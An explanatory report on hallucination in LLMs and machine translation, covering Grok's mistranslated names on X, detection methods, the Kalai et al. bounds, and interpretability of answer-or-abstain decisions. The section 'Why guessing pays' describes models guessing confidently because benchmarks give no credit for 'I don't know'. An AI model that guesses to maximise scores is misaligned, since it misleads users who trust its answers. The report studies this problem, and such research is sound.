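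An outdated list of office-holders explains Akazawa's other complaints less well. He said that X had turned his online meeting with Kuwait's oil minister, Tareq Al-Roumi, into talks with Qatar's energy minister, and an outdated list would not change the country. A broader explanation that covers both errors is that Grok replaced a less familiar name with a more familiar one from a similar context. Akazawa also reported a wrong name in a post about Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, but the news reports don't give the name that X displayed.

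Someone with access to the translator could tell these explanations apart by changing one word at a time. If Nishimura's sentence still produced "Hasina" after "Rahman" was replaced with an invented surname, the title and the country would be responsible. If only "Rahman" produced it, the cause would be Grok's associations with that name.

### How a translator comes to ignore its source

A translator chooses each word using two kinds of information, the source sentence and the words it has already written. Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, separates their contributions. Write x for the source, w for a possible next word and h for the translation so far. Then

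P(w | x, h) is proportional to P(w | h) × P(x | h, w).

The first factor is the probability of the word given only the unfinished translation. The second measures how well the source fits a translation that continues with that word. If a neural network has learned accurate probabilities, they will agree with the formula even though the network doesn't compute the factors separately.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model can get a clearly written name wrong. Suppose that after "Prime Minister" in a sentence about Bangladesh, the model's general knowledge makes "Hasina" 1,000 times as likely as "Rahman". The Japanese characters for "Rahman" should fit that name far better. If they favour it by a factor of 50,000, "Rahman" ends up 50 times as likely as "Hasina". If the model connects the characters with the name only weakly and the factor is 100, "Hasina" ends up 10 times as likely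 as "Rahman". The error would be less likely in a model with newer training data, which would start from better odds, or in one that read Japanese names more reliably.

With a language the model hardly knows, the second factor is nearly the same for every word. The formula then reduces to P(w | h), and the translator continues its own text as it would continue a story. Earlier errors make later ones more likely. Suppose the source favours the faithful word by a factor of 5 at every step, and at one step the preceding words favour an unfaithful word by a factor of 6. The unfaithful word is then slightly more likely, by 6 to 5. If the next word has to fit an accusation instead of a greeting, the preceding words may favour another unfaithful word by a factor of 50, which makes it 10 times as likely as the faithful one.

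Measurements inside dedicated translation models support part of this account. Researchers had suspected that a detached translation depends too much on its own earlier words and too little on the source. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this by estimating how much each source token contributed to each output word. The pattern of contributions within the source was a stronger sign of a hallucination than the overall balance between source and output.

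In an ordinary translation, the source words that contribute most to the output change as the sentence progresses. Xu and colleagues found that in hallucinations, the contribution often came from a small group of tokens and stayed much the same from one step to the next. The model still uses the source, but it keeps relying on the same fragments. The translation of Modi's post, with its "India", "77th" and repeated "Sukuriya", looks similar, though nobody has published such measurements for Grok.

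In one example, the English source was a sentence about Republicans Abroad, which was not running a similar election and would send no delegates to the convention. The Chinese output was a notice that a website's comment moderators may keep or delete any comment. No reading of the English seems to explain this output, but such a notice could easily appear in a corpus collected from the web.

### Memorised sentences and mismatched pairs

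Researchers first studied detached translations by making small changes to the input. In 2018 Lee and colleagues found that inserting a single token into a source sentence could make a neural translator produce text unrelated to it. They compared the translations before and after the change and counted a drastic fall in quality as a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) call this type a "hallucination under perturbation" and include hallucinations caused by misspellings and changes in capitalisation. The translation about peacekeeping funds that Shi and colleagues got after deleting a character is also of this type.

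The other type, a natural hallucination, occurs on an unaltered sentence. Raunak and colleagues drew this distinction in 2021. They linked hallucinations under perturbation to examples the model had memorised, and natural hallucinations to mismatched pairs in the training data.

Memorisation can make a translation model fragile because it lets the model fit a training pair without learning what each word contributes. For example, if a corpus contains one long legal sentence with a rare structure, a large network can learn to return its exact translation whenever the whole sentence appears. If a word is added, the sentence no longer matches, and the network has learned little else that would help translate it. Image classifiers have a comparable problem when they memorise wrong labels, since a picture similar to a memorised one can receive the same wrong label.

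Mismatched pairs barely lowered the average score in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, but the wrong translations there were all different, so the model had no single wrong answer to learn. But if faulty alignment pairs the same website notice with hundreds of different source sentences, the model learns that the notice can translate almost any sentence. The notice remains improbable when another translation clearly fits the source, but when the source is garbled or unfamiliar, few other translations have a high probability.

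An average score can also hide the problem. If one translation in 1,000 gives the user nothing of the original and the rest are unchanged, the average quality falls by about 0.1%, which most evaluations would not detect.

Natural hallucinations are rare in well-resourced languages. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues explain that a translator has less room to invent than a system that summarises documents or answers questions, because the source text determines most of the content. They studied large models that cover many languages, whereas most earlier work had used small models trained on one well-resourced pair, and found that hallucinations are more common in languages with little training data. Dhivehi is one of these languages, which makes the error in the translation of Modi's post less surprising, but their results are for older models and can't be used to estimate how often Grok hallucinates.

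### Detecting the errors

Anyone who reads both languages can easily recognise a detached translation, but the people who need a translation usually don't read both. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared several automatic detectors. The best was the probability that the translator had assigned to its own output, which requires no extra computation because the translator already calculates it.

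To compare sentences of different lengths, a program can average the logarithms of the word probabilities. The average is −0.51 if the translation model gives each word a probability of 0.6, and −1.61 if it gives each word 0.2. The program can flag every translation that scores below a chosen value. A detached translation often scores below it because the model gave all its words low probabilities.

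*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) describes 3,415 human-checked translations from a German–English translator trained on 5.8 million sentence pairs. Of these, 323 (9.5%) were hallucinations and another 1,044 contained less severe errors. The researchers had looked for suspicious translations, so 9.5% isn't the translator's overall hallucination rate. A translation in this set is "fully detached" if the source supports none of its content, and "strongly detached" if a significant share is unsupported. The translation of Modi's post would probably count as strongly detached because it kept the country and the number.

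Once a detector flags a translation, the sentence can be translated again. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had the model produce several alternatives for each flagged sentence, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and kept the one that scored best on a separate measure of quality. The share of correct translations among the flagged sentences rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucinations fell to a third of its earlier level. The detector was imprecise, since a third of the translations it flagged were already correct.

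The probability a translation model assigns to its output does not reveal an error when the model is confident and wrong, as it is when it copies a sentence instead of translating it. The model may be just as confident in a memorised notice once it has produced the first few words.

Other detectors compare the output with the source. One approach measures how much the source contributed to the translation, and another turns both sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* found that the second approach worked better. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* cites a study in which LLMs used as detectors outperformed BLASER-QE, a specialised quality model, for well-resourced languages and roughly matched it for the others.

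All these methods should work better on Modi's post than on Akazawa's, because a thank-you and an accusation have very different meanings, while the two sentences about meeting the prime minister of Bangladesh differ in little but a name. Most of the translation of Akazawa's post also depends on the source in the normal way. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* warns that LLM translators often produce text that is only partially or minimally detached from the source, and that its fluency makes the problem harder to find. Some studies leave such cases out. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) sorted translations into those with no, small, partial or full hallucination, but tested its detector only on the full ones.

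A narrower check would probably help more with names. A program could list the people and places in the source and look for a counterpart to each in the translation. "Hasina" would fail that check even if the program had no information about Bangladeshi politics. Training detectors of this kind requires data that mark the exact words at fault. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the unfaithful passages.

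Checking every translation takes time and money, and those that fail must be redone. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes addressing the problem during training instead. The method uses pairs of translations, one hallucinated and one sound, to train an LLM to prefer the sound one. Its developers report that this does not reduce overall translation quality.

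### How often LLM translators hallucinate

Voss (November 2026) wrote in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that LLMs hallucinate in 33% to nearly 60% of translations. The figures come from a real study, but the test used only sentences on which an LLM had already failed.

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba built the test because leading LLMs scored close to 0% on older ones. They collected 4.07 million English sentences and had four commercial LLMs translate each into one of 11 languages. Three other LLMs then checked the translations for hallucinations. Professional linguists reviewed the translations that at least two of them flagged, and confirmed and classified 5,435 cases.

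Seventeen LLMs translated the English sentences from those 5,435 cases. The lowest rate was 33.19%, for GPT-4o-mini, and most models were below 58%. A small translation model from ByteDance reached 83.99%. Sentences chosen because other systems had mistranslated them would be expected to produce alarming rates, though they could still help to compare models.

The original collection better reflects everyday use. Four models translating 4.07 million sentences produced about 16.3 million translations, so the 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about one in 3,000. This count is probably too low, because it leaves out any hallucination that fewer than two of the LLM judges noticed. Wu and colleagues found that the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest between 100 and 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Very short texts give the translator little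 context, which is a disadvantage for posts on a social network.

Most of these cases are not fabrications in this report's sense. Wu and colleagues count four kinds of failure as hallucination: untranslated text, text in the wrong language, endless repetition and invented additions. Text in the wrong language made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's cases and 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The models often confused related languages or scripts, writing Spanish instead of Portuguese, for example, or Chinese instead of Japanese. But 68.8% of the cases from Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max were invented additions. In one example from the test, the writer had got a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that it came from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

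The ranking of the models is less reliable than its precise scores make it look. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both finished in the top three, also served as judges and may have been lenient towards their own output. Wu and colleagues defend the judges by reporting 93.68% to 100% agreement with the linguists, but they measured it on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which those judges had helped to select. High agreement on those cases is weak evidence of how many hallucinations the judges miss elsewhere, or how often they flag a correct translation.

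The study's figures also largely exclude the two kinds of error seen on X. It tested only translations from English into 11 languages with plenty of training data, so it contains nothing like a post in Dhivehi. Its category for invented content covers additions such as Tmall, but a replaced name doesn't clearly fit there. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. No published figure shows how often Grok's translations on X contain either kind of error.

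### Where misreading ends and fabrication begins

Grok made another error with a name, but this one was a misreading, like GCtranslate's "semen growth". In October 2026 it translated a Hindi text about a stabbing on a flydubai flight and turned the captain, Smit Machchhar, into "Captain Mosquito Smith", according to Amar Ujala's *विमान में चाकूबाजी* (2026). The Hindi word for "mosquito" sounds almost the same as his surname. The translation is absurd, but anyone who knows Hindi can trace "mosquito" back to a word in the source.

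Grok's output contained a fabrication, though only one word long, because it asserted a meeting that neither the source nor the facts supported. "Rahman" cannot be read as "Hasina". If the Japanese politicians had given only the title "prime minister of Bangladesh", it would be fair to say that Grok had misread it as referring to the former prime minister. But both politicians gave a name, and the English contradicted it.

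Checking each claim in the translation against the possible readings of the source is therefore more useful than measuring the amount of invented text, which is a poor guide to the type of error. If a wrong reading could have produced the claim, the error is a misreading. If no reading could have produced it and it is false, it is a fabrication.

The last condition matters because additions can be true. If Akazawa had written only that he met the prime minister of Bangladesh, a translator might have added "Tarique Rahman" from memory, and the English would have been accurate. A model with older knowledge would have added "Sheikh Hasina" in the same way, and the English would have been wrong. A reader who checked only the facts would miss that the first translator had also added something Akazawa never wrote.

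The English version of Modi's post contains both kinds of error in one sentence. "This Sukuriya government" is probably a misread thank-you, and the claim that this government took part in anti-India campaigns has no basis in the corrected text. Once the thank-you had been translated as the name of a government, the sentence needed an action for that government, and nothing in the source fitted.

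## A chatbot asked for a birthday it does not know

In May 2025 the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM, for Kalai's birthday. The prompt told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it replied 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai was born in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles were wrong, as were the years, since Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001.

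Grok wrote "Hasina" although the correct name was in the Japanese post it was translating. The birthday prompt, by contrast, contains a name but no date, and the date can't be inferred from the name "Kalai". A model can give the right answer only if it learned the date in training or can look it up.

### Judging an answer and giving one

Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler task, judging whether a proposed answer is right. They divide all plausible answers into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. Half the examples in their imagined test come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are picked at random from E.

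Any language model can take this test, because it gives every possible answer a probability. The rule is to accept an answer if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. Let err_test be the share of test examples that this rule misjudges, and err the probability that the model produces an error when it generates an answer itself. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

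The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted answers and their total share of the training text.

The proof considers the two ways the rule can fail. If the rule accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as they occur among the random errors in the test. If the rule rejects valid answers that make up, say, 10% of the training text, the model must also put 10% of its probability, give or take δ, on rejected answers. Valid answers hold very little of that 10%, at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of it falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure can occur in only half of the test.

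In the formula for questions with prompts, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| is the smallest number of errors for any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the rule misjudges 20% of the test examples and δ is 0.01, the model gives a wrong date at least 38% of the time.

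The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the accepted answers had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training tends to keep δ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be very large because its answers would look nothing like the training text. Later training can also increase δ. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The bound therefore explains why a newly pretrained model gives wrong answers, but it does not set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

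### Facts that appear only once

OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses pet photographs to illustrate that some facts follow no pattern. A classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled pictures. If the pictures were labelled with the pets' birthdays instead, even the most advanced classifier would keep making errors, because a picture gives no clue to the date.

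Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen using a method of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays that are not in the corpus.

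For N training examples, of which a share s are the only example of their fact, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates per person and δ is zero, a model trained on 100 million examples must make errors at least 18.0% of the time. With one million examples, that minimum falls to 7.7%. With 10,000, the formula gives no positive minimum, because the correction for sample size is larger than s. Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable training method could keep errors below about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the true minimum in that case can't be much higher than 18.0%.

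The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training text. It has little bearing on Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in that text. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found a similar minimum without allowing for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer.

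Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier result on very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to produce an even larger share of false statements, but these models became less well calibrated as facts that appeared only once became more common.

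Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%, which supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and errors. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a test by researchers with no connection to the theory would add to the evidence.

### Why guessing pays

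In the training that follows pretraining, developers could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a random date has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know".

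OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini across all questions, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's.

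Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 50% confidence, a guess is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Other cases work out as follows:

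| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 0.5 (lose 1) | Threshold 0.75 (lose 3) | Threshold 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would score −56. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score zero, beating both. The comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

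This argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not how many false answers result from those tests. OpenAI writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations do influence which models and training methods developers choose. Measuring that influence would require training the same model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

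### The decision to answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the inner workings of the company's chatbot, Claude, to find what determines whether it answers a question or declines. They reported finding circuits, groups of connected parts of the network, that make Claude decline by default. When Claude has enough information about the subject, other parts of the network suppress these circuits and it answers. Some false answers arose when this suppression happened by mistake, for example because Claude recognised a person's name but had little information about them.

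This could explain the birthday error. Kalai has written many papers, so his name may appear often in a model's training data without his birthday. But the error came from DeepSeek-V3, and Anthropic's finding concerns Claude.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different pattern in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". This margin is like the one between "monitor" and "screen". If the margin is positive, the model is more likely to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

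When a question had no answer or the prompt lacked the information needed to answer it, the best answering token was still more probable than the best refusing one 27% of the time. The rate ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. In one case the margin was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best refusing one.

Parts of the network in earlier layers pushed the score towards answering, and parts in later layers pushed it back, often too weakly. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the later parts' output by 1,000, the number of unjustified answers barely fell. A small separate program that read the activity of all these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone did. The network therefore contained useful information about whether to answer, but this information did not fully reach the output.

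The circuits in Anthropic's study make the model decline to answer unless something stops them, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' models the tendency to answer comes first. The two studies used differently trained models and different questions. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, so an unfamiliar name was not the main difficulty. In both studies, though, the model can go wrong in deciding whether to answer as well as in choosing an answer. An ordinary image classifier doesn't decide whether to answer, because every output on its list is an answer.

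### Asking the same question again

DeepSeek-V3's three dates were all different, which suggests a way to detect invented answers without knowing the right one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question ten times. A program then grouped answers with the same meaning by checking whether two answers implied each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, and two different birthdays go into separate groups.

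The program calculates the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread. In the simplest version, it multiplies each group's share of the answers by the natural logarithm of that share, adds the results and reverses the sign. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If eight share one meaning and two share another, the entropy is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value means the answer may be invented.

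Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a 79% chance of receiving a higher entropy than a right one, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method that measured variation in wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 69%. The program can also be too strict. It treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, although both were acceptable.

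Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method misses errors a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. Varied answers don't prove fabrication, since a sentence like "Are you tired?" has several correct French translations. Repeating the question shows whether the answers agree in meaning, but if they don't, someone still has to work out why.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to separate wrong answers into types. They asked a Llama model and a Gemma model factual questions, each in many equivalent wordings and with different settings. If any version produced the right answer, they assumed that the model had the information but did not use it reliably. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they assumed that the information was missing or inaccessible.

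The second group made up 36% of the wrongly answered questions when the instructions asked only for an answer. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the group shrank to 4%. The instruction helped less than this drop suggests, because a question left the group if the model expressed uncertainty on even one version of it. The model may still have given a confident wrong answer to most versions of that question.

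Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that looked for signs of uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the errors that persisted after the invitation, though results varied widely between methods. Methods that used signals from inside the network worked better on these errors than methods that used the wording of the answer. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of them, while the other methods corrected very few.

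A weakness of this way of sorting errors is that a lucky guess counts as evidence that the model has the information. If a model picked birthdays independently and at random, ten attempts would include the right date only 2.7% of the time. But without the invitation to say "I don't know", Kim and colleagues' largest set of conditions combined 30 wordings, three instructions and five settings, and 450 random attempts would include the right date 71% of the time. Lucky guesses probably affect few of their results, since questions in the first group typically got a right answer from 13% to 17% of the rewordings, far more often than one in 365. They are more likely, though, on the many trivia questions that have fewer plausible answers than a birthday does.

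### Objects that are not in the picture

Multimodal models make a similar error when they report objects that a picture doesn't contain. A model asked whether there is a fork beside a plate may wrongly answer "yes" because forks usually lie beside plates in its training data. The picture should be enough to answer the question, just as the name "Rahman" should have been enough to choose the right translation, but a strong association can outweigh weak evidence from the picture.

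In a 2026 test, Kisel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose a class from ImageNet's list. It did so for 83.6% of the pictures in which the annotators had found no object from any class on the list.

That figure is far higher than the rate at which GPT-4o would invent objects in ordinary use, because the instructions did not allow the answer "none of these". Some of the answers were probably also misidentifications rather than inventions. For a picture of a domestic ferret, which has no ImageNet class, "polecat" would be the wrong name for an animal in the picture, while "fork" would be a fabrication. The annotators also labelled only objects that stood out, so GPT-4o may sometimes have named a small object they had left out.

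A blank image would give a cleaner test. A model that describes a fork in one can't have misread anything, and is in the same position as a chatbot asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Adding "none of these" to the list of classes would show how many of the other errors occur because the model was told to choose one.

### One kind of error or two

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the same statistical causes that make classifiers fail, such as a lack of examples or a model that doesn't fit the task. Their argument supports the view that misreading and fabrication have a common cause, because it also applies to errors where the prompt contains the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. This error is closer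 to a misreading than to an invented birthday, but the bound covers both because it counts any invalid answer as an error.

The bound does not cover every ambiguous input. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong only because of something the prompt left out. Kalai and colleagues say such cases don't fit their definition, which judges an answer by the prompt and response alone. Their theory therefore links fabrication to misreadings of clear inputs, but leaves out misreadings of many ambiguous ones, such as "I saw a crane."

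Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, go further and treat both a false fact and a summary that contradicts its source as signs of an inaccurate internal model of the world. An evaluator has to state whether the answer should match a document or reality. This makes results easier to compare, but errors with the same name can still need different remedies.

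*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) distinguishes mistakes from hallucinations in computer code. It describes mistakes as errors of syntax, logic or recall, which can result from ambiguous input, and hallucinations as invented facts or functions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead bases the distinction on evidence. Under its definition, a model hallucinates when it presents an answer based only on patterns from its training as if it were based on material it had been given.

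Sorting errors by whether the system had the evidence it needed is more useful for deciding how to fix them. Giving more weight to the word "growth", which was already in the source, could correct GCtranslate's tendency to choose a frequent meaning. No change in how DeepSeek-V3 processes Kalai's name would reveal his birthday. The model needs a search tool, training data that contain the date, or a reason to decline. Even with search, it may need to decline because the search may find nothing, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

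Declining to answer is easier to build into a chatbot than into a translator or a classifier. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever making up a fact. A translator could also ask which meaning the writer intended, but it would be nearly useless if it refused every sentence with more than one reading. The difference is one of degree, because a chatbot that declined too often would also be useless.

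The scattered birthdays are weaker evidence for the distinction. They show that the model had no stable answer, which is also true of a translator choosing between two equally likely genders. However, the translator can choose only among readings of the source, while the prompt about Kalai allows any date in the year.

### "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "fabrication"

Computer-vision researchers first used "hallucination" for a desired result. "Face hallucination" software, such as a well-known 1999 algorithm by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, sharpens a small, blurred picture of a face by adding plausible detail. Researchers later applied the word to failures. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy wrote that his language model had "hallucinated" a link in a citation, and in 2017 researchers at Google used the term for translations unrelated to their source. By 2018 researchers were also using it for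 objects that an image-recognition system detected where there were none.

Researchers working on summaries and on text generated from tables had a related concern. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2017 and 2020 in which fluent output did not match the records or documents it was based on. In each of these tasks, an evaluator could compare the output with an input. Chatbots often have no such input, so evaluators began comparing their output with facts about the world. Meta warned in 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 might hallucinate, meaning make "confident statements that are not true", and newspapers began using the word after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

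Critics object that the word "hallucination" makes software sound like a person who perceives things that aren't there, although a chatbot asked for a birthday perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the term's use "appalling", partly because it makes ordinary errors seem like harmless quirks.

"Confabulation" fits the birthday case better. Doctors use it for false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, without meaning to deceive. But it still compares software with a patient, and researchers disagree about what it covers. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily, as when a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for questions that a model never gets right, however they are phrased,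 so the sotorasib answers would not qualify. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word as Farquhar and colleagues do and adds that, for short answers, other researchers call the same thing fabrication.

In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 40.46% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". It describes the output without assuming a theory of memory or perception, so it fits both an invented birthday and an anti-India campaign added to a translation. However, people also use it for deliberate lies, and nothing in the birthday example shows an intention to deceive.

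Whether a study defines its term matters more than which term it uses. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 lead authors in hallucination research, and 23 said researchers should separate confident errors from answers that express uncertainty. Only four said their own papers had done so.
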